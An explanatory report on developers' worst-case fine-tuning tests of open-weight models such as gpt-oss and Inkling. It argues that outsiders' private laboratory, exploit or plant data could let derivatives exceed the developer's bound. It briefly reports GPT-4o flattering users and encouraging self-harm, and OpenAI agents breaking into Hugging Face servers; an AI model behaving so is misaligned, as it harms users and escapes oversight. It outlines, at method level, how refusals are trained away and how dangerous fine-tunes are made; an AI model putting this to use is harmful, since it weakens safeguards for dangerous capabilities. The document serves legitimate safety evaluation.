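# Private Domain Data and the Limits of Developers' Worst-Case Fine-Tuning Tests

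## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and the developer's worst-case test

Worst-case fine-tuning is a safety test that an AI developer can run on a model before publishing it. The developer trains the model further to make it as dangerous as possible in a field such as biology or hacking, then measures what it can do. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning, or MFT, and used it in 2025 before releasing its two gpt-oss models. The test is meant to show how dangerous outsiders could make the model after its release. It only works if they can't make the model much more dangerous than the developer did. One reason to doubt this is that some outsiders own data the developer has never seen.

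A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, and they hold whatever the model has learned. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), in a file of about 61 GiB, small enough for a laptop's disk. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the file on computers it controls, and customers send their questions there. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares such a model to a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with."

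Open-weight models tend to cost less than closed ones, and their owners can adapt them. They can also be useful in a crisis. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, the site's staff investigated with open-weight models because the guardrails on the leading closed models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it.

A derivative is any model someone makes by further training or modifying a released one. People also publish derivatives, so someone can use one without having the skill or data to make it.

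### How a model gets its knowledge

Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. The model guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and a procedure then adjusts the weights to make the right guess slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens of general text, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. For the larger gpt-oss model, training took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

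Suppose a brewery downloads an open-weight model. The model can already explain what yeast does and why beer spoils, because the internet has plenty of material on both. But it has no information about the brewery's fourth tank running warm in August, or what the last head brewer did about it. Those facts are in forty years of batch logs that nobody outside the brewery has read.

The simplest way for the brewery to add its logs to the model is continued pretraining. The model is trained to predict the next token in the raw logs, as in the original pretraining but on far less text. This can add knowledge of the field, but it does little to teach the model how to answer a brewer's questions.

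The brewery would use supervised fine-tuning for that. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, and supervised fine-tuning does this with finished examples. Somebody writes questions, such as "the gravity has not moved in two days, what should I check?", along with good answers, and training pushes the model towards answers like those.

Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains a model on its own attempts at a task. The brewery gives the model the records from the first three days of an old fermentation and asks what to do next. It again uses its logs, this time to score each attempt against what happened to that batch, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. No one has to write example answers, but someone needs tasks and a reliable way to score the attempts.

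A rival with a hundred times the computing power could train a model that is better at brewing in general, but without the logs, the rival would still have to guess about the fourth tank.

### Why the released version is the wrong thing to test

A company that serves a closed model can return to an earlier version if an update proves harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that it flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall. When OpenAI released the model, it acknowledged that it could not add protections or revoke access if attackers retrained it for harm. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026),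 which covers how the lab assessed its own open-weight model, Inkling, also calls release irreversible.

The protections that ship with an open-weight model are easy to remove. Anyone who runs the model can switch off the filters around it. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training undoes that. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found removing the safeguards from several open-weight models "pretty trivial and low-cost." Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the hobbyists' word for a model stripped of its refusals.

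A test of the released model can badly understate its dangerous knowledge, because a model that declines to answer scores nothing, however much it knows. Earlier open-weight releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, came with figures on how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who introduced malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that such figures describe only the released model, while a determined attacker will use a modified one.

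Removing refusals only exposes what the model could already do, but fine-tuning can also add new abilities, as the brewery's did. The person adding them may mean no harm. Wallace and colleagues point out that a dangerous capability could arise as a by-product of training for ordinary science or security work.

A developer cannot test derivatives that do not exist yet, but it can build a very dangerous one itself and treat it as a stand-in for the rest. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from such adversarial fine-tuning before release.

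### The line the model must stay below

Several developers have written policies that set capability thresholds, against which the result of such a test can be compared. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governed gpt-oss, deals with severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

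The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means help beyond what that person would get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a threat through connected equipment without human involvement.

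The 2021 baseline makes High a measure of absolute risk, the danger a model poses in itself. A developer may also ask about marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases can pass the threshold even if each is only slightly more capable than the last and so adds little marginal risk.

OpenAI decides whether a model has reached High partly by comparing its test scores with warning thresholds set in advance, and partly by the judgement of an internal Safety Advisory Group. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the definition leaves open whether a High model enables 0.01% of novices or all of them. Guerra describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long path to an attack, and says that end-to-end risk is very hard to test.

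OpenAI still uses these levels. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical in cybersecurity, the first time the company had given any model that rating. The wording may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way.

A developer can still release a closed model that crosses a threshold. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes how OpenAI offered a model rated "Critical" to a small group of vetted customers. An open-weight developer cannot do the same, because it cannot vet the people who download its model. The safeguards that researchers have tried to build into the weights do not hold up well either. Casper and colleagues report that the best resistance to survive independent attack lasted several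 hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which is not much work for an attacker. In practice, then, a developer has to withhold an open-weight model that an attacker could train up to High. If it wrongly concludes that its model stays below High, it will find out after people have downloaded copies.

### The bounding claim and the objection to it

The worst-case test can justify a release by itself only if, roughly, no derivative made by outsiders will be more dangerous than the developer's own worst-case fine-tune. This report calls that condition the bounding claim.

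There is a good case for it. Everyone starts from the same weights, and the developer knows those weights better than anyone. It also owns the software that trained them. OpenAI leaned on this when it reported that gpt-oss had stayed below High "even with robust fine-tuning that leveraged OpenAI's field-leading training stack." A large developer employs specialists in exactly this kind of training, can pay biologists and security experts to prepare material, and can set its stronger closed models to producing practice problems. The attacker whom Wallace and colleagues set out to imitate was already formidable, with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, though unable to build a comparable model from scratch. (A group that could do that would hardly need the download.)

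OpenAI had also put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning before the test began, which left less room for improvement. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected further training to bring targeted gains but no dramatic jump in general ability. The High threshold concerns novices, who would struggle even to assemble the developer's training data. The bounding claim is very likely right for a lone extremist with a rented processor.

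OpenAI does not quite make this claim, however. The paper's title refers to "estimating" worst-case risks, and Wallace and colleagues say they may have undershot the model's maximum capability, in part because their training data were small in scale and covered the relevant skills incompletely. The *Preparedness Framework* is blunter. In it, OpenAI regards any one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge later, because techniques keep improving, which is a different concern from missing data. Elsewhere the company's language is stronger. Wallace and colleagues say they want to understand the "ceiling" for misuse, and the model card describes conditions designed to test the model's "upper-bound capabilities." Taken together, these statements seem to describe a serious estimate with an admitted error of unknown size. Deciding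 to release the model means treating that error as acceptably small for every derivative anyone will ever make.

The objection is that skill and compute do not supply missing data. Most of the case for the bounding claim compares two parties who train on the same material, in which case the better equipped party should win. But some outsiders may have a data advantage, meaning useful data that was absent from both the model's pretraining and the developer's worst-case fine-tuning. Better training software will extract more from the developer's records, and a capable model can infer some of what they leave out, but neither will recover the result of an experiment that somebody ran once, recorded in a notebook and never published. On this view, the developer is in the same position as the brewery's rival.

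Three kinds of private data illustrate the worry. Laboratories keep unpublished protocols and the corrections people made after a procedure failed, which can capture some of the tacit knowledge (know-how learned by doing and seldom written down) that a beginner lacks. Security firms, governments and criminal groups hold collections of exploits, working code that takes advantage of software flaws. Chemical manufacturers have decades of records of production-scale runs in their plants, including the runs that went wrong.

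Few dispute that private domain data exist, but the open question is how much they would help someone fine-tuning a model. Private records might make a model much better at a hazardous task than public text, web search and synthetic examples already do, or they might raise its test score by a few points without moving it across the threshold. The developer's greater skill and compute might also make up for lacking these data in its own test.

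Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need to obtain training data holds attackers back. The developer can include easily obtained data in its own test, and few attackers will have data that are very hard to get. The test's main gap is therefore data that the developer can't get but someone else already has. Many people who hold such data are experts who need little help from a model, but a derivative model trained on their records could make their knowledge available to novices.

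## What has to be true for the test to cover every derivative

How dangerous a derivative can become depends on the base model B, the stock of data D its maker can train it on, the training method M and the computing power K. The highest score a person could reach on some dangerous task with these four inputs is C(B, D, M, K).

The developer's worst-case test is an attempt to find this maximum with its own D, M and K. An outsider starts from the same B, because B is the download, but has other data D′, another method M′ and other compute K′. If the bounding claim is true, then for every outsider

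C(B, D′, M′, K′) ≤ C(B, D, M, K).

The developer searches for the best result over the data it has, while the claim is about the best result over the data that anyone has. D′ plays no part in the test. To see how the claim could be true anyway, imagine lending the outsider the developer's data. The outsider would then reach C(B, D, M′, K′), and subtracting that from both sides gives

C(B, D′, M′, K′) − C(B, D, M′, K′) ≤ C(B, D, M, K) − C(B, D, M′, K′).

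The left side is what the outsider gains by training on its own data instead of the developer's, and the right side is the developer's lead in method and compute. The bound holds only if no outsider's gain exceeds that lead.

Suppose the developer's fine-tune scores 60 on a brewing exam, and the brewery would score 50 if it used the developer's data and its own less skilled staff. The developer's lead is then 10 points. If the brewery trains on its logs, the bound holds at a score of 57 but fails at 65. Even at 65, the developer was right to release the model if the threshold is 70. The decision would be wrong only if the logs added 20 points, 10 to make up the developer's lead and 10 more to reach the threshold.

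The lead also shrinks with time, because M′ and K′ keep improving after the developer has finished its test.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker "able to collect in-domain data for harmful capabilities." But OpenAI had to simulate this attacker with data it could get itself, so the test used D where it should have used D′.

### Six conditions for private data to matter

A data advantage makes a release decision wrong only if all of these hold:

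1. The data were absent from pretraining and from the developer's test. A trade secret that someone posted on a forum in 2019 may already be in the weights. Documents that a developer filtered out of pretraining are a different case, because the developer still has them and can put them back for its own test.
2. They bear on a step where people fail. Thorough records of something the model already explains well will add little.
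3. There is enough material for the model to learn from it.
4. Nothing else can replace them. The developer may be able to get the same skill into the model through reasoning from general knowledge, web search, synthetic examples or repeated trial, which often works in software.
5. Someone who has the data can train on them and wants to. A chemical company has lawyers, customers and no obvious reason to build a dangerous model. But a thief who copied the records, or an employee who left with them, would count as a holder too.
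6. The gain is bigger than the developer's lead and the margin below the threshold put together.

For any one holder this is a demanding list, and most private data will fail it somewhere. The trouble is that the developer's claim covers everyone. If a thousand holders each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting all six conditions, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of them did would be about 63%. (They would not really be independent, since everyone starts from the same weights, but the general point survives.)

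Some of the conditions also tend to occur together. The hardest records to replace are often the ones people made while failing at a difficult step.

### A worked example with three steps

A beginner wants to make beer with wild yeast from an orchard, and asks a model for help. They have to collect a sample and get it growing, then separate one pure strain from everything else that lives on the fruit, then keep that strain healthy through a full-sized batch. Suppose their chances of success at these steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If the steps are independent and the beginner gets one attempt at each, the chance of beer is

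0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216.

The brewery's logs are full of batches that stalled halfway. A model trained on them might raise the last step from 0.3 to 0.6, which doubles the total from 0.216 to 0.432. If someone else's superb records on collecting yeast from fruit raised the first step from 0.9 to 0.99, the total would rise only to 0.238. The total grows by the ratio of a step's new chance to its old one, so improving a step that already works nine times in ten can raise the total by at most a ninth.

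An ordinary test could easily miss this. If a developer asked the same number of questions about each step and averaged the scores, the logs would raise the average only from 0.67 to 0.77, even though the beginner's real chance of success had doubled.

The example also shows how repeated attempts can replace data. A beginner with no logs who can attempt the last step three times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, which is better than one attempt with the logs. That assumes the beginner can make three batches and can tell when one has failed. If a batch takes six weeks and the only sign of failure is a slightly odd taste, the logs help much more. Logs don't help with some steps, because the beginner's weakness there is poor manual skill.

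### Can fine-tuning teach a model new facts?

A developer could once have answered the whole objection by saying that fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues gave good evidence for this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each of a large set of quiz questions many times, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

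The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When it was performing best on fresh questions, it had learned most of the known examples and only a small share of the unknown ones. If training went on until it had learned everything, it began to get wrong things it used to know. The relationship was close to a straight line:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned),

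where accuracy is in percent and each bracket is a share of the whole training set. When the training set held nothing but unknown facts, accuracy on other questions fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% once the model had memorised the lot. Someone adding laboratory records this way might get a model that knows the new procedure and has become unreliable about ordinary chemistry.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced this damage in small open-weight models and found a way to prevent most of it. One model learned about 95% of 8,000 new facts, but its accuracy on facts it had known before fell by about 15 points. They then trained it again using self-distillation, which penalized it for drifting away from the answers of a copy saved early in training. This time, accuracy on the previously known facts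 fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well.

They also found that most of the damage came from new facts interfering with old facts about similar things, not from a lack of room. When the model learned that an invented city with a plausible name was in Greece, it started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It forgot almost nothing when the new names were random codes, even after a million new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, that a model becomes more likely to produce its newly learned answers even in irrelevant contexts.

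A model with 7 billion parameters has plenty of room for a company's archive. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies and estimated that they stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, they estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

Repetition is the harder requirement to meet. The models stored 2 bits per parameter only after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in varied wording, and 1 bit after 100 exposures. A laboratory notebook tends to record each fact once. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, though putting a marker in front of the useful text cut the loss to a factor of 2. An owner who knows which pages of the archive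 matter therefore has an advantage over a thief who has only copied it. These figures come from models trained from scratch and may not hold closely for fine-tuning.

Having a language model rewrite the documents many times gets around the shortage. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Continued pretraining on the raw text made Meta's Llama 3 8B worse at answering questions about them. They then had GPT-4 pick out the people, places and ideas in each text and write about the relationships among two or three of these at a time, which produced 455 million tokens. After training on this larger set, the model's accuracy without access to the texts rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Simple paraphrasing did not work nearly as well.

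*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got much further by using seven fixed prompts to produce up to 3,200 rewrites of each of 200 Wikipedia passages. The 7-billion-parameter model being trained wrote all the rewrites itself. Its accuracy on questions about the passages rose from 31.3% to 91.3%, compared with 91.4% when it had the passages in its prompt. On the articles and books that Yang, Band and colleagues had used, *SPA* did slightly better than the earlier method with gpt-oss-120b as the generator, which cost about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4. So an outsider with a small archive can download one of the models at issue and use it to make the training data.

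Could the developer do the same and write its way to the missing facts? The mathematical model that Yang, Band and colleagues built to explain their results suggests not. Treat everything the documents mention as a point, and every relation they state as a link between two points. Training on the raw text teaches the stated links. If one page connects A to B and another connects B to C, a rewrite can add the link from A to C. After t rewrites, the share of all possible links that the model knows is roughly

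p + R × (1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ).

Here p is the share that the documents state outright and R is the further share that follows from them. The sum describes how quickly the rewriting reaches different groups of pairs, where μₖ is the size of each group and aₖ is its rate. As t grows, the sum goes to zero and the model's knowledge approaches p + R. A developer that keeps rewriting its own documents can get everything they imply, but not a result in somebody's notebook that no chain of links connects to those documents. In practice this limit is less strict, because the model doing the rewriting brings knowledge of its own.

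By 2026, "fine-tuning can't teach facts" is no longer a good reply to the objection. But all these experiments used small models and tested them on questions about facts or texts, and answering a question about a procedure doesn't show that a model can help a beginner carry it out. Tang and colleagues also say they did not test intensive numerical reasoning, so their results are weaker evidence about chemical plant records, which are mostly numbers.

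### Using private documents without training

Someone with private documents may not need to train a model. They can paste a document into the prompt, or use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches an index of the whole archive and fetches relevant passages for each question.

Retrieval works well. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested three older models on events from 2024, after the models' training had ended. The questions had four options, so guessing scores 0.25. One model, Mistral-7B, scored 0.276 unaided, 0.320 after continued pretraining on the raw articles, and 0.654 with retrieval. Supervised fine-tuning on questions about the same events did best, at 0.813, though some of that gain probably came from practice with the question format. In the experiment by Yang, Band and colleagues,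 retrieval alone reached 60.4%, compared with 56.2% for training on the synthetic text, and using both reached 62.6%.

The model does not even need background knowledge of the subject. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model kept from learning about biological threats could still answer questions about them when its prompt included a text containing the answer. They add that nobody seems to have tested whether such a model can find the right text as well as a model with that knowledge on complex real-world tasks. Human experts search better than beginners, so the model without the knowledge may well search worse.

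*From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) explains that retrieval also depends on the model recognising when it needs to look something up, and that a model with partial knowledge of a subject will often give a confident wrong answer instead. Retrieved facts also stay outside the weights, where the model can't combine them as easily with the knowledge it already has. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one hybrid design, in which a separate module for each private field feeds its knowledge into a base model whose own weights never change.

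A released model with a search index attached is not a derivative, because nobody has modified the model. The bounding claim could therefore be true of every derivative and still not cover what an outsider can do with the downloaded model and a folder of private files. Retrieval also makes the fifth condition easier to meet, since building an index takes much less skill than a good training run. But the files have to accompany the index, whereas an owner who publishes a fine-tuned model can pass on much of what it learned from the files without handing them over.

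### Why absolute claims suffer more than marginal ones

The owner of private data can train more than one base model on them. The brewery can use its logs to train either the newest open-weight release or last year's.

Suppose that, using only public data, the brewery could score 50 on the exam with the new model and 48 with an older rival, and that the logs add 25 points to either. It can then score 75 with the new model or 73 with the rival. If the threshold is 70, a developer that claimed its new model would stay below it was wrong by 5 points. But the new model still adds only 2 points to what people could already download, so a developer that claimed only this would have been right, without anyone having to know what was in the logs.

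This offers some reassurance to a developer that defends its release on marginal grounds, but none to one that promises to stay below an absolute threshold such as OpenAI's High. The effects of private data also do not always cancel out. A stronger model may learn more from the same messy records, widening the gap between the new model and the old one.

The gap between two models can widen even if both learn equally well. In the orchard yeast example, suppose an older model gets the beginner through the first step half the time instead of nine times in ten, and is otherwise just as good. The beginner's chance of beer is 0.12 with the old model and 0.216 with the new one, a difference of 0.096. If training on the logs raises the chance of success at the last step to 0.6 for both models, the chances of beer become 0.24 and 0.432, and the difference doubles to 0.192. A comparison without the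 logs would not show this increase, nor would one like OpenAI's, which compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with rivals it had not fine-tuned.

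## What developers tested, and which data they had

OpenAI's gpt-oss study, from August 2025, is the most detailed public account of a worst-case test. OpenAI did not release the malicious models, but it described the training data by type, which roughly shows what the developer's D contained and lacked.

### The simulated attacker

OpenAI imitated the skilled, well-funded attacker described earlier, who can collect data on the dangerous subject but cannot build such a model from scratch. It trained a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model with the software it uses to train its own reasoning models.

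Wallace and colleagues trained one malicious version of gpt-oss for biology and another for cybersecurity. They skipped AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI's framework tracks, because gpt-oss was far below the High level there and they doubted that more fine-tuning would raise it that far.

The developers removed the model's refusals by giving it unsafe requests and rewarding it for complying. The model then refused almost nothing and lost little or no general ability. They next trained it on tasks from the field in question to make it more dangerous, again mostly with reinforcement learning.

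Reinforcement learning works best on tasks the model already sometimes gets right, while an archive of laboratory notes is better suited to continued pretraining, which OpenAI did not try. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much gpt-oss would learn from a large collection of raw documents, public or private.

### The biology data

The training data for the biology version came from five kinds of source:

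- public test questions on biology, chemistry and laboratory procedures, from published collections
- OpenAI's internal sets, including multiple-choice chemistry questions and a brainstorming set on tacit knowledge, which it made with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with national-security experience of dangerous biological agents
- laboratory procedures from the internet, with mistakes that OpenAI's o3 model had inserted for gpt-oss to find
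- web-browsing tasks that OpenAI had already used to train Deep Research, its tool for researching questions online
- the unsafe requests from the refusal training

OpenAI had a data advantage, since few attackers could commission a set like Gryphon's. That advantage supports the bounding claim for novices, but much less so for a company with a working laboratory, because hardly any of the listed data comes from laboratory work. Only the brainstorming set seems likely to contain much unpublished know-how.

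OpenAI made the set of faulty procedures because early experiments had shown that the model trailed human experts most at finding such mistakes. Having o3 insert the mistakes had the advantage that every example came with a right answer. But the mistakes were limited to ones o3 could produce, and o3 was also below expert level at finding them. A laboratory's own records contain mistakes people actually made, including some that looked fine at the time. OpenAI trained on an imitation of those records, so the study can't show how much more the model would have learned from real ones.

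### How much more dangerous the biology model became

The biology version improved substantially on many tests. One test asked for long answers about creating biological threats. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues report that most of the overall improvement came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool, so the specialist data must have contributed less. Perhaps there was too little of it, it was the wrong kind, or gpt-oss had already learned most of what such data could teach. Private records might help a good deal if the data were too sparse, but perhaps not if the model had little left to learn. The published results fit both explanations. Wallace and colleagues plotted scores against training steps and attempts per question. A plot against the amount of expert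 data would have been more useful here, because scores still rising at the end would suggest that more data would help.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, because it had already placed o3 below High. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. In one of these, ProtocolQA, models must explain how to fix a published laboratory procedure that contains an error. OpenAI reports that every model scored below the median expert's 42%. The models also scored below the expert threshold on a new test that OpenAI built from unpublished procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran further tests. The fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average, but SecureBio judged it less reliable and less thorough overall.

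It is hard to tell how much room this left below the threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the study's methods and describes o3 as close to High. o3 had already beaten expert baselines on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA. OpenAI was also treating ChatGPT Agent, launched less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology.

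So the case for placing gpt-oss below High depended heavily on its weakness at troubleshooting laboratory work. This is a problem for the bounding claim, because troubleshooting is the skill that a laboratory's records of failed experiments would most likely improve. The second condition from the previous section, that the data bear on a step where people fail, looks easier to meet here than the average score suggests.

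This argument has limits. ProtocolQA uses published procedures with glaring mistakes, and a private archive about other procedures might not help with those. Training gpt-oss on practice material for this skill did not bring it to expert level, so the obstacle may have been the model's general ability rather than a shortage of examples. OpenAI also noted that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use in laboratory work that requires visual observation.

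### Why the hacking model barely improved

For the cybersecurity version, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), exercises where players find and exploit a planted flaw to obtain a secret string. The challenges came from public competitions and included high-school and college-level problems. The model had a terminal with standard security tools and a web browser that blocked sites with the solutions. OpenAI held back the professional-level challenges for the final test.

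The score on professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and ended about three points below o3's. OpenAI also set up five exercises on simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. No model completed any of them unaided. (OpenAI's two documents disagree about what happened with hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success, but in the model card OpenAI reports none.)

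The changes that had helped most in biology did little in cybersecurity. gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, it made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools, and dropping promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge.

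Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, including supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3. None added more than four percentage points.

They also estimated what an attacker could achieve by simply trying again. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. But a model often fails twice for the same reason, so they added a term α to allow for related attempts:

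share of challenges solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

After fitting this to gpt-oss's scores, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker might manage that when searching open-source code on private machines, but hundreds of failed attempts on someone else's live network would be much harder to hide.

A private collection of exploits would probably not have changed the result for this model, since it rarely failed for lack of knowledge. Such a collection might matter more for a stronger model. Thinking Machines Lab cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. An open-weight model that good at using tools would fail for different reasons than this one did, and missing knowledge could well be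 among them.

### The gaps OpenAI acknowledged

Wallace and colleagues report that their small training sets lacked, for example, real-world zero-days (flaws that a software's maker doesn't yet know about), although the capture-the-flag (CTF) problems covered cryptography well. CTF designers plant a flaw and make sure someone can find it, so a model trained only on these competitions gets little practice searching code that may have no usable flaw.

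They also say that more pretraining might have achieved what reinforcement learning could not, because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning. They give the example of restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. OpenAI had those documents and could have done this itself, but it did not have the same access to other people's zero-days.

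There is some evidence that the gain would have been small, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved. Wallace and colleagues take this to suggest that attackers may not get quick gains from extra biology pretraining. But thinning out a broad range of biology texts is a much milder step than removing the most hazardous ones, and we can learn little from either about documents that OpenAI never had.

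Their remaining worry was that they had given the model fairly basic tools. Other researchers have had better results with systems that track progress and divide the work among several agents. This matters for private data too, because an outsider with better tools has less of the developer's lead to make up.

### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. It compared the fine-tuned model's performance in biology with that of three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. In SecureBio's tests it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

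Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, and they acknowledge that their results therefore understate how dangerous those models could become. As a partial substitute, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appeared to be DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the three rival models. This made the comparison cautious in one way, because fine-tuning the rivals would presumably have raised their scores and reduced gpt-oss's lead. But because OpenAI didn't measure how the rivals responded to new training data, it could not tell whether private records would widen that lead.

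In their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, Wallace and colleagues conclude that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited." This claim concerns marginal risk, not the High threshold.

### What outside reviewers could ask for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before running the final experiments. It gave them a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from a malicious version of o4-mini. It then fine-tuned gpt-oss after receiving their advice.

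METR reports that a reviewer's recommendation was in scope only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days using obtainable data. That limit is understandable for a company about to release a product, but it rules out the most direct test of the objection. For example, a reviewer could not usefully suggest that OpenAI spend six months negotiating for a drug company's records of failed batches and then test what the model learned from them.

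METR notes that OpenAI also did not ask it to consider whether it would be dangerous for a biology start-up to do major retraining on gpt-oss and release the new weights, because the start-up would have more resources than the attacker in the threat model. Yet this is close to the case that should worry us most, since the start-up may have its own laboratory data and novices could use the retrained model. OpenAI's conclusion, read strictly, covers only outsiders no better equipped than the attacker it imagined.

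Within those limits, the reviewers improved the data. METR urged OpenAI to train on material closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI responded with the procedures that o3 had inserted errors into. METR also got OpenAI to rerun ProtocolQA after finding that an earlier version overestimated performance.

METR and OpenAI published different counts of the recommendations OpenAI adopted. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and says it acted on 11. METR counts 17 of its own and says OpenAI reported adopting 9. These figures are compatible if the other reviewers made 5 recommendations and OpenAI adopted 2 of them. The adopted recommendations in METR's table add up to 8, probably because METR counts one, on clear criteria for High, as only partly addressed.

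The counts of urgent recommendations are harder to reconcile. OpenAI says that reviewers marked 12 as high-urgency and that it acted on 9 of them. METR says it marked 6 of its own as high-urgency. That leaves 6 for the other reviewers, but they can have made only 5 recommendations in total. Someone must have split, merged or relabelled a few items.

The partly addressed recommendation matters more than the arithmetic. METR asked what scores would make a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not say what they were or how it had chosen them. Without them, an outsider cannot calculate how far below High the fine-tuned gpt-oss was, and so cannot say how large a gain from private data would have been enough to change the decision. (METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR says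 that it made one material edit at OpenAI's request and that its conclusions did not change.)

### Inkling and the test without new knowledge

In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists 975 billion parameters for Inkling, about eight times as many as gpt-oss. The company tested both models internally and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

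Thinking Machines Lab also ran what it calls a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities. It trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them for dangerous knowledge and skills. It reports that these versions gave no new uplift, meaning no additional help towards causing harm, and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

This resembles the first part of OpenAI's procedure, the removal of refusals. Thinking Machines Lab does not describe further training on biology or hacking tasks. Its test of the bounding claim is considerably weaker than OpenAI's because D contained little or nothing about the dangerous subjects.

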